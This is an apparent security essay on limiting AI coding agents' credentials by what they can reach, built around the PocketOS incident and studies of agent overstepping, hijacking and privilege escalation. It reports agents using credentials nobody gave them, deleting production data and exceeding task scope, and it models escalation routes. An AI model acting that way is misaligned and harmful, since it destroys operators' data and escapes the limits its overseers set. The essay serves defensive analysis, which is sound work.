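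Crane says every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types, limited to one workspace or one project, and says the token in this case had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. Even the narrowest type he lists seems to be limited by project and environment, not by type of action, so Crane may be right that he couldn't have created a token that only changed web addresses. Railway later recovered the data and now delays every deletion for 48 hours so that customers can undo it.

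The evidence about why the agent acted is weaker. When Crane asked it afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation, which may not match what produced the action. Crane published the final command and the explanation, but no log of the earlier steps.

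The agent's explanation also doesn't mention taking the token, which is what matters most here. The agent admits to guessing, to a destructive action nobody requested and to not reading Railway's documentation. It quotes a rule against guessing and another against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Crane is right that deleting a database goes against the spirit of the git rule, but nothing he quotes told the agent to leave other people's credentials alone.

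### Persistent search or one short step

The chain matches the token route arrow for arrow:

```
PocketOS:     agent → unrelated file → token → Railway account → production data
Token route:  A → R → T → B → P
```

The path was also latent until that afternoon. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. The chain therefore stayed in place because he didn't know about it, not because he thought nobody would find it.

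However, there is little evidence that the agent searched persistently. Crane writes that it "went looking" for a token, but neither he nor Abdelwahab says how many files it opened or how long the search took. A single search of the code might have been enough to find the token. If the agent's explanation is accurate, it didn't know that the path led to production.

If Crane's account is right, the PocketOS incident is good evidence for step 4, because an agent doing ordinary work used a credential nobody had given it. It adds very little support for step 3, because the agent doesn't seem to have worked out a long chain. But it shows that an agent can do serious damage by following a chain without understanding where it leads.

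*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes another agent, which began installing software after reading routine material that contained no attack. It made changes within one project, then across the whole system, and then attempted administrator operations, without checking at any stage that it had permission. A researcher noticed and stopped it after 12 minutes. The agent blamed a misunderstanding of the word "continue", which is another explanation given after the fact. Its instructions were ambiguous, but it had also been given an explicit order to stand down.

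### How often agents overstep in ordinary tasks

Two incidents can refute the assumption that agents never overstep by themselves, but they can't show how often agents do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. Every task contains some source of pressure but can be completed without overstepping.

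Zhang and colleagues ran all the tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three programs that give a model its tools. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate for each combination ranged from 10.5%, for one with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for one with Z.ai's GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. This doesn't follow, because the researchers started from known failures and put a temptation in every task, and a normal working day probably contains fewer temptations. The 19.2% also covers every kind of overstepping, not just the use of credentials that agents find.

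The study tests Ji and colleagues' assumption directly. It includes 87 pairs of tasks, each with one version that contains a malicious instruction and one that contains an ordinary pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the malicious instruction and 23.5% with the ordinary pressure. One possible reason is that developers train models to recognise malicious instructions but find it harder to train them to recognise ordinary reasons for overstepping.

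The study also offers weak evidence of persistence. When a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace, the model went on to search files outside the workspace and read a private finance file. It was still exploring when it reached the 35-step limit. At high reasoning effort, 22% of this model's runs reached that limit, mostly without completing the task. The tasks were short, with a five-minute deadline, so the study can't show what such an agent would do in a day.

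A second test gave coding agents only harmless requests, such as tidying a folder. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 scenarios and recorded whether the agent also did something the user hadn't authorised, such as deleting the only copy of a file of passwords. Across about 7,500 runs with 15 combinations of model and coding program, agents did so 10.8% of the time on average. The table gives the rates for the three models tested in all four programs.

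| Program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues think this is because OpenHands asks before it continues. But Zhang and colleagues tested three programs, including OpenHands, and the rates of overstepping differed by less than two percentage points. A program's setup may therefore matter more than which program it is.

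Qu and colleagues' rates may be a little high. A human reviewer checked 50 runs and rejected about a quarter of those that the scoring rules had flagged, and all the errors came from one type of scenario. Collecting credentials is one of the 24 types that Qu and colleagues tested, but their overall rates also count deleted files and changed settings. Neither study's headline rate therefore measures what matters most for the token route, which is how often an agent in A's position would find the deployment token, T, and use it.

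Developers' reports on new models are less specific. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, about 11 weeks before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic noted that "overly agentic behavior" had increased when the model operated a computer, but judged the increase too small to affect the release. In a later report, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that the model's internal workings suggest it recognises these actions as transgressive. Anthropic gives no rate for either finding.

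### What agents do beyond their target

Security tests raise a different question, which is whether an agent told to attack one target will go on to attack another. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests this with 30 tasks that an agent can complete only by going outside its limits. Five of them involve reusing credentials the agent has found. This is a severe test of restraint, but A's job is to repair code, and no one has told it to attack anything.

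In AISI's tests with live internet access, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In a later AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models also went beyond their test environment in the Hugging Face incident, and a Gemini model used exposed credentials in a test.

AISI's second result seems to show that the newer model is more inclined to overstep, but the figures combine tendency with ability:

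```
Share of runs with a completed attack
  = share of runs in which the agent tries × share of those tries that succeed
```

Suppose both models tried an attack in 30% of runs. Astra would complete attacks in 29.2% of runs if about 97% of its tries succeeded, and Sol would do so in 6.3% if 21% of its tries did. The two models could therefore be equally likely to try and differ only in skill. Astra might even try less often than Sol and still complete more attacks. The risk to the company under attack depends on how often attacks succeed, so a more capable model would have to try less often to pose the same risk.

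### Prompts, unclear limits and training

One objection is that researchers push agents into this behaviour. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that agents doing routine work in a simulated company got past access controls and gave themselves more privileges in "a meaningful fraction of runs". Irregular acknowledges that its prompts contained motivational language and that common instructions to treat errors as problems to get around contribute to the behaviour. In one of its three scenarios, a malicious user also asked for the secret that the agents leaked, so they did not leak it spontaneously.

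The objection is fair, and a better test would run the same tasks with and without those instructions. But Irregular says such wording is standard practice because it helps agents finish their work. If so, many companies will be using it. The objection also doesn't fit PocketOS well, since both rules the agent quoted were meant to make it cautious.

A related objection is that agents overstep because nobody has made the limits clear. Qu and colleagues tested this with 76 pairs of scenarios, identical except that one version stated what the user consented to. In Claude Code, GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the scenarios with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% with the statement and 15.8% without it. Much of the overstepping therefore seems to happen because agents guess wrongly about what the user wants. However, when other features of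 the tasks also varied, the effect on GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points, so a clear statement may help less in varied work.

Letting agents ask questions may help as well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of other runs. This is only a correlation, and a setup that makes an agent ask may also make it more cautious in other ways.

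On the token route, if T works, an agent that misunderstands its limits can reach the production administrator, P, as easily as one that ignores them. The reason for the overstep matters more when choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions can reduce misunderstandings.

Training may also lower the rate. OpenAI says that it strengthened its alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, after the Hugging Face incident, and that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fast Company Middle East, one of OpenAI's new tests checks whether a model exceeds its scope when given a difficult or impossible task. This resembles the situation in which A can't complete a repair and comes across T.

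These are a developer's tests of its own product, but the claim is plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that average rates ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across models, so the way a developer builds a model probably affects how often it oversteps. If later models almost never used credentials they had found, step 4 would be much weaker for overstepping. But the rate can rise from one version to the next, as Anthropic observed in one area with Opus 4.6. A company that relied on A's restraint would have to retest it after every change to the model, the instructions or the program around them.

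### When an outsider steers the agent

An outsider may still be able to hijack an agent that never oversteps on its own, for example by planting text in the repository, R, or the ticket system, S. If the model follows the planted instruction, tests in which somebody told an agent to search are then relevant to A.

How often a model uses paths it was not asked to use depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts to hijack it failed. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

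Coding was the setting where this model resisted every hijacking attempt, yet it deleted PocketOS's data during a coding task with no attacker involved. Resistance to hijacking is poor evidence that an agent won't overstep on its own. Mythos 5 also sometimes took reckless actions, despite having the best score yet on an outside test of resistance to hijacking.

A hijack can also be hard to detect. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which is about agents on supercomputers, warns that account-level security may register only permitted commands issued with valid credentials. On the token route, A would at least be presenting a token that nobody had issued to it, which could be noticed. A hijack on the ticket route would be harder to detect. If a planted instruction led A to write the wrong comment, and the other team's automation, H, responded by changing who holds P, neither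 A nor H would have done anything that its permissions forbid.

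## Whether reachability should be the limit

AI agents can find some escalation chains, and they sometimes use paths nobody asked them to use. Step 5 of the argument is that a credential's limit should therefore be reachability. Whether this is right depends on what the company is deciding.

### Granting, repairing and estimating loss

A company decides at least three things about escalation chains: which permissions to grant a new credential, which existing chains to repair first, and how much loss to expect, perhaps to set a budget.

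Estimating expected loss requires a probability. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, defines risk as likelihood times impact in its guidance on software flaws. If a company has 100 chains, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss, its expected loss is $100,000 a year. Reachability shows only that all 100 chains work. If the company treated each one as certain to cause a loss, it would expect to lose $100 million.

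Ranking repairs also requires some idea of likelihood. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) compares two invented routes to the same production data, one through the database's own defences and the other through login details stored on a developer's computer. Multiplying the paper's probabilities of getting past each layer gives one in ten billion for the database route (the paper wrongly gives one in a billion) and 0.045% for the developer's computer. The data is reachable by both routes, so a company that considered only reachability would have no reason to start with the developer's computer. It could still set aside chains that lead nowhere important, but where most users have a path to the top-level accounts, the list of repairs would remain long.

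Granting is different because the decision has to hold for as long as the credential lasts. In that time, the developer may replace the model behind the coding agent, A, and the company may rewrite A's instructions or let it work for longer. Any of these could change the chance that A completes the token route to the production administrator, P, but none changes whether the route exists. That is probably the best reason to use reachability when granting, even if the chance is small today.

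*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* similarly argues that nobody can misuse a credential that the company withheld from the start, however capable the agent becomes. But withholding the deployment token, T, from A isn't enough, because A can read it in an old file.

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends ranking most software repairs by the likelihood of attack. But for limiting what an intruder can reach, it recommends favoring controls that hold against an attacker with "unlimited patience", such as expiring tokens and the absence of a network path.

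### From more likely to reachable

Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps thinks AI makes existing paths to valuable targets more likely to be used, even if it creates no new ones. He reasons that these paths already work, so attackers need only more opportunities to start and a faster way to finish, and AI provides both.

This conclusion is weaker than step 5. A risk could rise tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, and still be acceptable to a company. Atkinson also applies his conclusion mainly to repairs, which he wants companies to rank by the paths they close and not just by the number of weaknesses. His point about opportunities to start matters less for an agent's credential, because A already has access to the company's systems and doesn't have to break in.

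Repetition could close the gap between Atkinson's conclusion and step 5. Suppose A has a 0.1% chance of using the token route in each run, and the runs are independent.

```
Chance of at least one use in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63
```

Over 1,000 runs, the chance is about 63%. A company that runs A 50 times a day would reach 1,000 runs in 20 days, and after 100 days the chance would be over 99%. If runs are independent and the chance per run is fixed and above zero, the cumulative chance for any reachable path will eventually exceed whatever total risk the company accepts. So if a credential lasts long enough, the company would make the same decision whether it used practical exploitability or reachability as the limit.

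The calculation also works across paths. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an attacker who tries 100 independent paths to a target, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has about a 9.5% chance of reaching it.

### When runs resemble one another

A's runs are unlikely to be independent, because they share a model, instructions and a repository. If A ignores the old file in one run, it will probably ignore it in the next. The table compares three situations in which the average chance per run is 0.1%. A "set-up" is one combination of model, instructions and company systems, and the company doesn't know which kind it has. In the last two columns, the other set-ups never use the path.

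| Runs | Independent runs | 1% of set-ups use the path in 10% of runs | 0.1% of set-ups use it in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

If agents' behaviour differs mainly between set-ups, the 63% figure is far too high for a typical company. The expected number of uses in 1,000 runs is one in every column, but correlation concentrates them in a few companies. In the 10% case, about ten of 1,000 companies with independently varying set-ups would be affected, each with around 100 uses of the path.

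Correlation also makes testing more informative. In the 10% case, 50 clean runs would reduce a company's chance of having a bad set-up from 1% to about 0.005%. If the runs were independent, a company would learn very little from 50 clean runs, because about 95% of companies would get that result anyway.

However, a clean test applies only to the set-up that the company tested. If each change of model or instructions has an independent 1% chance of producing a bad set-up, the chance of at least one bad set-up in ten changes is nearly 10%. The repetition argument therefore still partly holds for a company that often changes its agent, though the number of changes may matter more than the number of runs.

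### Controls that stop a persistent searcher

The security firm TrustedSec objects that persistence has limits. In *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, whose title refers to a video-game cheat that lets players walk through walls, it argues that AI makes it easier to keep trying but doesn't change what an attack requires. A system that enforces its rules will still reject an invalid token, and a machine with no connection to another part of the network doesn't gain one "because someone wrote a better prompt".

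The article's main example shows that persistent search can find serious flaws but is unreliable. Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, set four agents to search the source code of WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and told them to keep going when their first attempts failed. They found a chain of flaws that could give an outsider administrator control of a standard installation, in code that people had examined for over twenty years. WordPress has since released fixes. But TrustedSec notes that someone else could run the same model on the same code and find nothing. Kues also had to tell the agents to assume a typical installation, because models otherwise tend to rely on conditions that no attacker could create.

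TrustedSec is right about controls that block, but its point is compatible with step 5. A control that stops every attempt removes an arrow from the permission graph, so under the limit that route is no reason to refuse A its credential. The objection does count against a limit based on the graph-only bound, which ignores such controls. A company that has checked that a control blocks a route should be able to count that route as closed.

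It isn't always obvious which controls block an attack. TrustedSec lists rate limits among the defences that still work at machine speed, while Anthropic lists them among those that become much less effective against a patient attacker. Both can be right, because a limit of one attempt per minute applies to a fast agent as much as to a person, but the token route's average of 80 attempts would still take only 80 minutes.

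A control can also block in one place and not in another. TrustedSec describes companies with fifteen years of overlapping products and exceptions, where one department enforces a control and another only uses it to record violations, so the arrow remains in the second department. TrustedSec expects attackers who can keep trying with little effort to benefit from this inconsistency. It advises companies to limit what an intruder can reach from one compromised account, which in practice is close to what step 5 recommends.

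### Ranking by likelihood

The main alternative to reachability is to estimate which weaknesses attackers will use and deal with those. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, runs an established system that makes such estimates for software flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published flaw a probability that somebody will observe an attack using it within the next 30 days.

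A ranking of this kind can save a lot of work. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites research finding that attackers had exploited only about 5% of flaws, while companies repair about 16% a month. Companies would have more than enough capacity if they could pick the right flaws. EPSS is also improving. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by Empirical Security, which helps develop the system, reports that the new version scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the previous version on the same data. On this measure, random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1.

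Still, EPSS measures less than a company needs to know when it issues a credential. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that the score doesn't account for an organisation's own controls or estimate how much damage an attack would do. There are also so many low-scoring flaws that attackers use a fair number of them. Mell and Spring combined past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that attackers had already exploited each flaw. A list of every flaw with at least a 10% chance still covered no more than 60% of those that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded as exploited. A company can tolerate such gaps when ranking repairs, but they would be a serious weakness in a rule meant to keep A away from P.

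The 30-day period matters too, because a credential may last much longer. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) uses the repetition formula to convert the score to a full year, "naively assuming" that it stays constant, so a 1% score becomes about 11.5%. In an example from Mell and Spring, a flaw never scored above 16% over 20 successive periods, but its combined chance of exploitation was 70%.

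Mell and Spring treat this combined figure as a lower bound because attackers who have exploited a flaw once are more likely to do so again, but that doesn't justify the bound. The formula multiplies the chances that a flaw stays unexploited in each period, so it needs the chance of a first attack given that none has happened yet. EPSS ignores past exploitation, so its scores may average over flaws that attackers have used and flaws they haven't. If so, the scores are too high for unexploited flaws, and 70% could be an overestimate. The same applies to A, since a clean record should lower the estimated chance for its next run.

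Nothing comparable to EPSS appears to exist for permission chains. The closest products do something else:

- Permiso's *Quantify Your Identity Risk* describes a score from 0 to 100 for each account, based on whether it is behaving unusually, whether somebody has probably compromised it, and how much damage it could do. This doesn't estimate the chance that an uncompromised agent will complete a chain.
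- Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a catalogue of permission combinations that allow escalation in Amazon's cloud. Each entry lists the conditions that the escalation requires, but the features Datadog describes don't include a likelihood.

Atkinson points out a difference between software flaws and attack paths that partly explains the gap. A flaw in a popular product exists wherever companies run that product in the affected configuration, but a path depends on how one organisation has arranged its accounts. Analysts can therefore combine observations of the same flaw at thousands of companies into one estimate. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that an earlier version of EPSS was trained on 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts. Nobody could collect comparable data for the token route, which exists at one company.

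Likelihood should be easier to estimate for single arrows than for whole chains, because many companies have the same arrows. Any Amazon customer with a combination of permissions listed in Datadog's catalogue could have the same escalation problem. Security firms could record how often intruders and agents use each type of arrow and estimate a likelihood from that. Combining those estimates into a figure for a whole chain would still be difficult, because steps that need the same abilities aren't independent. Data about intruders might also be little help in predicting what an agent does when it comes across T while repairing code.

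For now, a company that used practical exploitability to decide what to grant A would largely be guessing. A guess can still help the company order repairs, since a mistake mostly means fixing things in the wrong order. It is much harder to rely on a guess when a mistake could give A control of the live systems.

### Missing arrows

Reachability is easier to compute than likelihood, but the result is only as good as the graph. SpecterOps says its mapping tool for Amazon's cloud evaluates "supported" policies and, at launch, covers only selected services, so a chain through another service would be missing. A graph could also omit the power to approve access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes how an agent may have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve somebody else's access to it.

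So if P doesn't appear on A's list, the company knows only that it hasn't found a chain to P. The computed list is therefore not a true upper limit on A's authority. It may also contain chains that can't work, but a false warning about the payroll system doesn't protect P if the chain to P is missing.

A correct graph can also go out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that a company may remove a network connection but leave a role or token that leads to the same target. It also warns that misconfigurations and forgotten exceptions can recreate paths the company thought it had closed, and recommends continually checking that closed paths stay closed.

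These problems weaken any claim that reachability provides a guarantee, but they aren't a reason to use likelihood instead. An estimate of how likely A is to complete a chain usually starts from the same graph, so it also omits any chain missing from that graph. A company can allow for missing arrows by putting more than one blocking control between A and its most important systems, so that one overlooked arrow won't necessarily be enough for A to reach P.

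### Intermediate standards

A company could also choose a standard between these two, such as counting a target as reachable only if a searcher could get there within a stated number of attempts.

Suppose the company chooses 1,000 attempts, which would take A a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each. The token route takes at most 156 attempts on the earlier figures, with 39 candidates at each of four steps and feedback after every step, so P counts as reachable. If A got feedback only at the end, it would face about 2.3 million combinations. A thousand attempts would then have about a 0.04% chance of success, and P would count as unreachable.

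But the credential may stay valid for many runs. If A made 1,000 runs of 1,000 attempts, each in its own random order, the chance of at least one success would be about 35%. If the runs shared notes and never repeated a combination, the chance would be about 43%. The stated number therefore has to cover all the attempts anyone could make with the credential, and the company would have to raise that number as searching became cheaper.

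This standard works best when some system enforces the number, for example by permanently locking the account. A rate limit that resets doesn't enforce it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends rate limits for a different purpose, to expose attempts at escalation so that somebody can respond.

Whether a response comes in time depends on the harm. SpecterOps (2025) points out that tools that detect intrusions and account misuse try to act after the abuse has started. If A adds itself to a group, staff can remove it. But the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a company can't take back customer data once somebody has published it. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that monitoring has to account for attacks that succeed by persistence, without exploiting a flaw.

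This is a reason to apply strict reachability only where harm would be severe or irreversible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to backups, arguing that the authority to delete them or change their retention rules belongs in a separate administrative domain, out of reach of the agent's normal escalation path. It also warns that an agent that cannot delete a backup directly may still be able to do so indirectly.

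Protecting backups can also make other harm less serious. If PocketOS's recent backups had been out of the agent's reach, the company could have restored its data without depending on Railway. A strict limit on a few targets can therefore make some chains to other targets tolerable. Backups can't undo a leak, however, so confidential data needs its own strict limit.

Difficulty of repair, like severity, is a reason to be strict. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues for restrictive layers around systems that are hard to verify or impossible to patch, such as industrial controllers. A company might put such a system on its strict list even if the likely damage were moderate, because it couldn't quickly repair a flaw that an agent found.

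Parkinson and colleagues propose a more gradual approach, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent's authority can change as its task requires, but more consequential changes should face more resistance. Something outside the model has to enforce that resistance, such as a person who must approve consequential changes, because agents can't be left to manage this themselves. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

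Strict reachability for severe outcomes seems the most defensible of these standards for deciding what to grant. Under it, the company doesn't have to estimate how persistent A will be, and it can rank less serious chains by likelihood. It still has to follow every chain to its end, because a harmless-looking build service can lead to P.

The strict standard can't settle every case. An agent that manages backups may need a permission the standard forbids, so the company would have to rely on approvals and monitoring, or not use an agent for that job. But A's job is to repair code and comment on tickets, and neither task requires control of the live systems. If P can destroy the company's data or copy its customers' records, the standard requires the company to close both the token route and the ticket route before it issues A's credential. If A could reach only a disposable test copy, and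 nothing beyond it, the company could issue the credential and put the chain leading to that copy on its repair list.

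## Setting credentials by what they can reach

To apply the strict standard to the coding agent, A, the company can follow a procedure with six steps:

1. Give A an identity of its own.
2. List the outcomes that A must never be able to bring about.
3. Find every secret that A can read, and add it to what A holds.
4. Compute what A can reach.
5. Remove arrows from the permission graph until A can't reach any forbidden outcome.
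6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 whenever the graph changes.

Step 1 shortens the list that the computation starts from. If A ran under a developer's login, the list would include everything that developer can access. Vinay Thakker of KloudStax, interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), recommends giving an agent its own identity even when it works for one person. Each request would also carry that person's identity, and the agent could do only what both have permission to do. A could still get the deployment token, T, if both A and the developer have permission to read the repository, R, that contains it.

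The outcomes in step 2 should be harms, such as deleting the company's data, because several accounts may be able to cause the same harm. In the example, only the production administrator, P, matters. If there were several such accounts, the analyst could add an imaginary point that all of them lead to and look for routes to that point.

Intruders already do something like step 3. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* describes the August 2025 theft of tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales agent. The thieves used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations, then searched the data for more credentials.

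Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, also gives a reason for step 6. An agent's access tends to grow as developers connect it to new tools, and nobody reviews the total. But A's reach can grow even if its own permissions stay the same. Somebody might save a new token in R, or another team might give its automation, H, a new permission. The company therefore has to watch for changes anywhere in the graph, not just in A's account.

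### The cheapest way to break every route

Suppose each arrow has a score that combines the work of removing it with any useful activity the company would lose. The scores below are invented. B is the build service and S is the ticket system.

```
Token route:    A –100→ R –1→ T –3→ B –20→ P
Ticket route:   A –100→ S –2→ H –30→ P
```

The calculation accounts for A's usefulness by giving the arrows from A to R and from A to S a weight of 100 each, because A couldn't do its job without them.

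A *cut* is a set of arrows whose removal breaks every route, and a *minimum cut* is a cut with the lowest total weight. These two routes share no arrows, so the minimum cut consists of the lowest-weight arrow on each, R–T and S–H, with a total weight of 1 + 2 = 3. The company deletes T from the old file and has a person check each request from S before H acts on it. A keeps both permissions it needs.

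Removing the easiest arrow on each route can take more effort than necessary when routes overlap. If 12 routes all ended with the arrow from B to P, and closing each one separately took 2 units of effort, closing them all that way would take 24. Removing the shared arrow would take only 20.

Standard algorithms find the minimum cut quickly, even in a large graph. They treat each cost as the capacity of a pipe and calculate the greatest possible flow from A to P, which equals the cost of the minimum cut. This works if each step needs only one thing. When steps need two things at once, finding the cheapest set of repairs can take too long to be practical. The company can then ignore one of the two requirements, which is safe but may lead to unnecessary repairs.

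### Hiding a credential or limiting its power

The cut that costs 3 works only if A can't get T from anywhere else. Suppose somebody once pasted T into a ticket that A can read. Deleting T from the old file then leaves this route open:

```
A → S → T → B → P
```

The company can't remove the arrow from S to T because it doesn't know the arrow exists, so the arrow's cost is effectively infinite. The minimum cut is now T–B and S–H, which costs 3 + 2 = 5. To remove T–B, the company narrows T's powers so that, for example, T can check the status of a build but can't start one. The forgotten copy loses the same powers as the original.

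| Arrows removed | Cost | What could still go wrong on the token route |
|---|---|---|
| R–T and S–H | 3 | A finds another copy of T |
| T–B and S–H | 5 | A finds a different credential that gives control of B |
| B–P and S–H | 22 | A finds a route to P that avoids B |

Limiting what T can do is more reliable than hiding it. B alone controls T's permissions, so the company can limit them by changing one setting, whereas hiding T requires finding every copy, and copies could be anywhere. Another copy quite likely exists in this case, since the project's history keeps deleted files and A may have stored T during an earlier run.

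If losing control of P would cost 1,000 units, the extra 2 units are worth spending when the chance that A finds and uses another copy of T exceeds 0.2%. A company that follows the strict standard doesn't need this estimate, because it can't show that T has no other copy and the cheaper cut therefore doesn't meet the standard.

Some companies hide credentials behind a proxy, a program that adds the credential to the agent's requests so that the agent never sees it. This protects against leaks. In a test by the identity company Okta, described in SC Media's *Phishing the agent*, an agent asked only to complete a form entered all its stored passwords and keys into it.

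But a proxy doesn't necessarily reduce what an agent can reach. If a proxy added T to every request that A sent to B, A could reach P without reading T. Thakker recommends proxies but warns that they concentrate an agent's authority without removing it. He would give each agent its own identity at the proxy and limit where that agent can send requests. For the token route, the proxy would also have to restrict what A can ask B to do.

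### Whether the agent would still be useful

One objection is that a strict standard would leave agents with no useful access, because almost everything in a large organisation reaches almost everything else. The *Heat-ray* study supports the claim about reach, since nearly all the machines it sampled led to more than 1,000 others. SC Media warns in general terms that very restricted access will prevent an agent from doing its job.

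However, the standard rules out only the outcomes on the company's list, so A can reach thousands of ordinary machines and still meet it. The example also shows that a company can break every route to P without removing anything A needs.

The repairs may instead disrupt other people's work. Narrowing T's powers could stop the nightly build, and a human check could slow down everyone who relies on H. In a company that has neglected its permissions for years, the repairs could take months, which is a good reason to keep the list of forbidden outcomes short. Repairs close to P also protect it from later agents, so the company wouldn't have to repeat all the work every time it adds one.

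The objection is strongest when an agent's job seems to require a permission it is denied, such as changing live systems. Thakker suggests separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. The agent can write a change and test what it would do, but the change must pass the same review as one written by a person before it is applied. This keeps much of the agent's value if writing the change is most of the work. It helps less if the company wanted the agent to respond to faults at night, when no reviewer is available.

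Oso found that even active workers leave most of their permissions unused, which suggests that companies could remove many permissions without much effect on daily work. But the permissions that complete an escalation chain may be among the ones workers use.

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which labels each agent, tool and database, then allows a call, blocks it or asks the user, depending on the path that led to it. In their tests, agents completed tasks about as often with these rules as without them. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each tool, reduced task success by up to 34%. It also wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless actions in tasks that needed several tools.

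So strict control doesn't have to make agents less useful, although a poor design can. In tests with several agents, SEAgent raised success by up to 10.7%. That gain may have little to do with access, because SEAgent also selects which parts of earlier conversations an agent sees.

These results are only indirect evidence about the strict standard, because SEAgent controls calls within an agent system, while the standard could require changes to tokens and automation that other teams use. A better test would give agents the same repair jobs before and after a company reduces what its credentials can reach, and count the builds and tickets that fail elsewhere.

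### Expiry, per-task permissions and approval

Companies often limit agents with short-lived credentials, permissions that last for one task, and human approval. These controls affect different arrows.

| Control | What it removes | What it only delays |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential for A | Nothing while the credential is valid | Both routes |
| Short-lived T | T–B, for copies that have expired | Nothing, if A finds T while it still works |
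| Permissions for one task | A–R or A–S, when the task doesn't need it | The same route, until a task does need it |
| Human approval | The arrow behind the check, if reviewers refuse harmful requests | The same arrow, if they approve out of habit |

Suppose A's credential lasts 15 minutes, which is long enough for 30 attempts at 30 seconds each. On the earlier figures, with feedback after every step, A has about a 1.2% chance of completing the token route in one run. If it starts over in a new random order each time, its chance over 100 runs is about 70%. If it keeps notes between runs, it will usually finish in three or four runs. Expiry would limit how long a thief could use A's credential, but it wouldn't stop A from reaching P.

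Expiry works much better when the company applies it to T, because the copy in the old file would soon be useless. Thakker also suggests tying a token to the machine that requested it, so a copy won't work elsewhere. He warns that a short-lived token offers little protection if the agent also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new short-lived tokens.

Letting credentials expire can cause failures too. A network administrator quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* blamed a major outage on an agent using an expired credential. Poor records for non-human accounts made the fault slow to trace.

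Permissions for one task can work if they are narrow enough. If A could read only the folders it needed for a particular repair, it would rarely be able to open the old file. Michael Scott, the security chief at the data-access firm Immuta, similarly wants permissions to disappear when the work is finished, and sub-agents to receive only what their part of the task requires (Help Net Security, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*).

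But unless the company erases A's notes between tasks, it has to compute A's reach from everything A may hold across all its tasks. Even narrow permissions can start a chain. Thakker would let a ticket-sorting agent write only to routing and labels, but if H acted on labels, the agent could still start the ticket route.

Human approval can remove a link from a permission chain if the action can't proceed without it and the reviewer understands the request. But @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports NIST's warning that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by reflex. NIST gives the example of a "flight plan" that sets the agent's range of actions in advance. If software outside the model enforces that range, reviewers can concentrate on the few requests that fall outside it.

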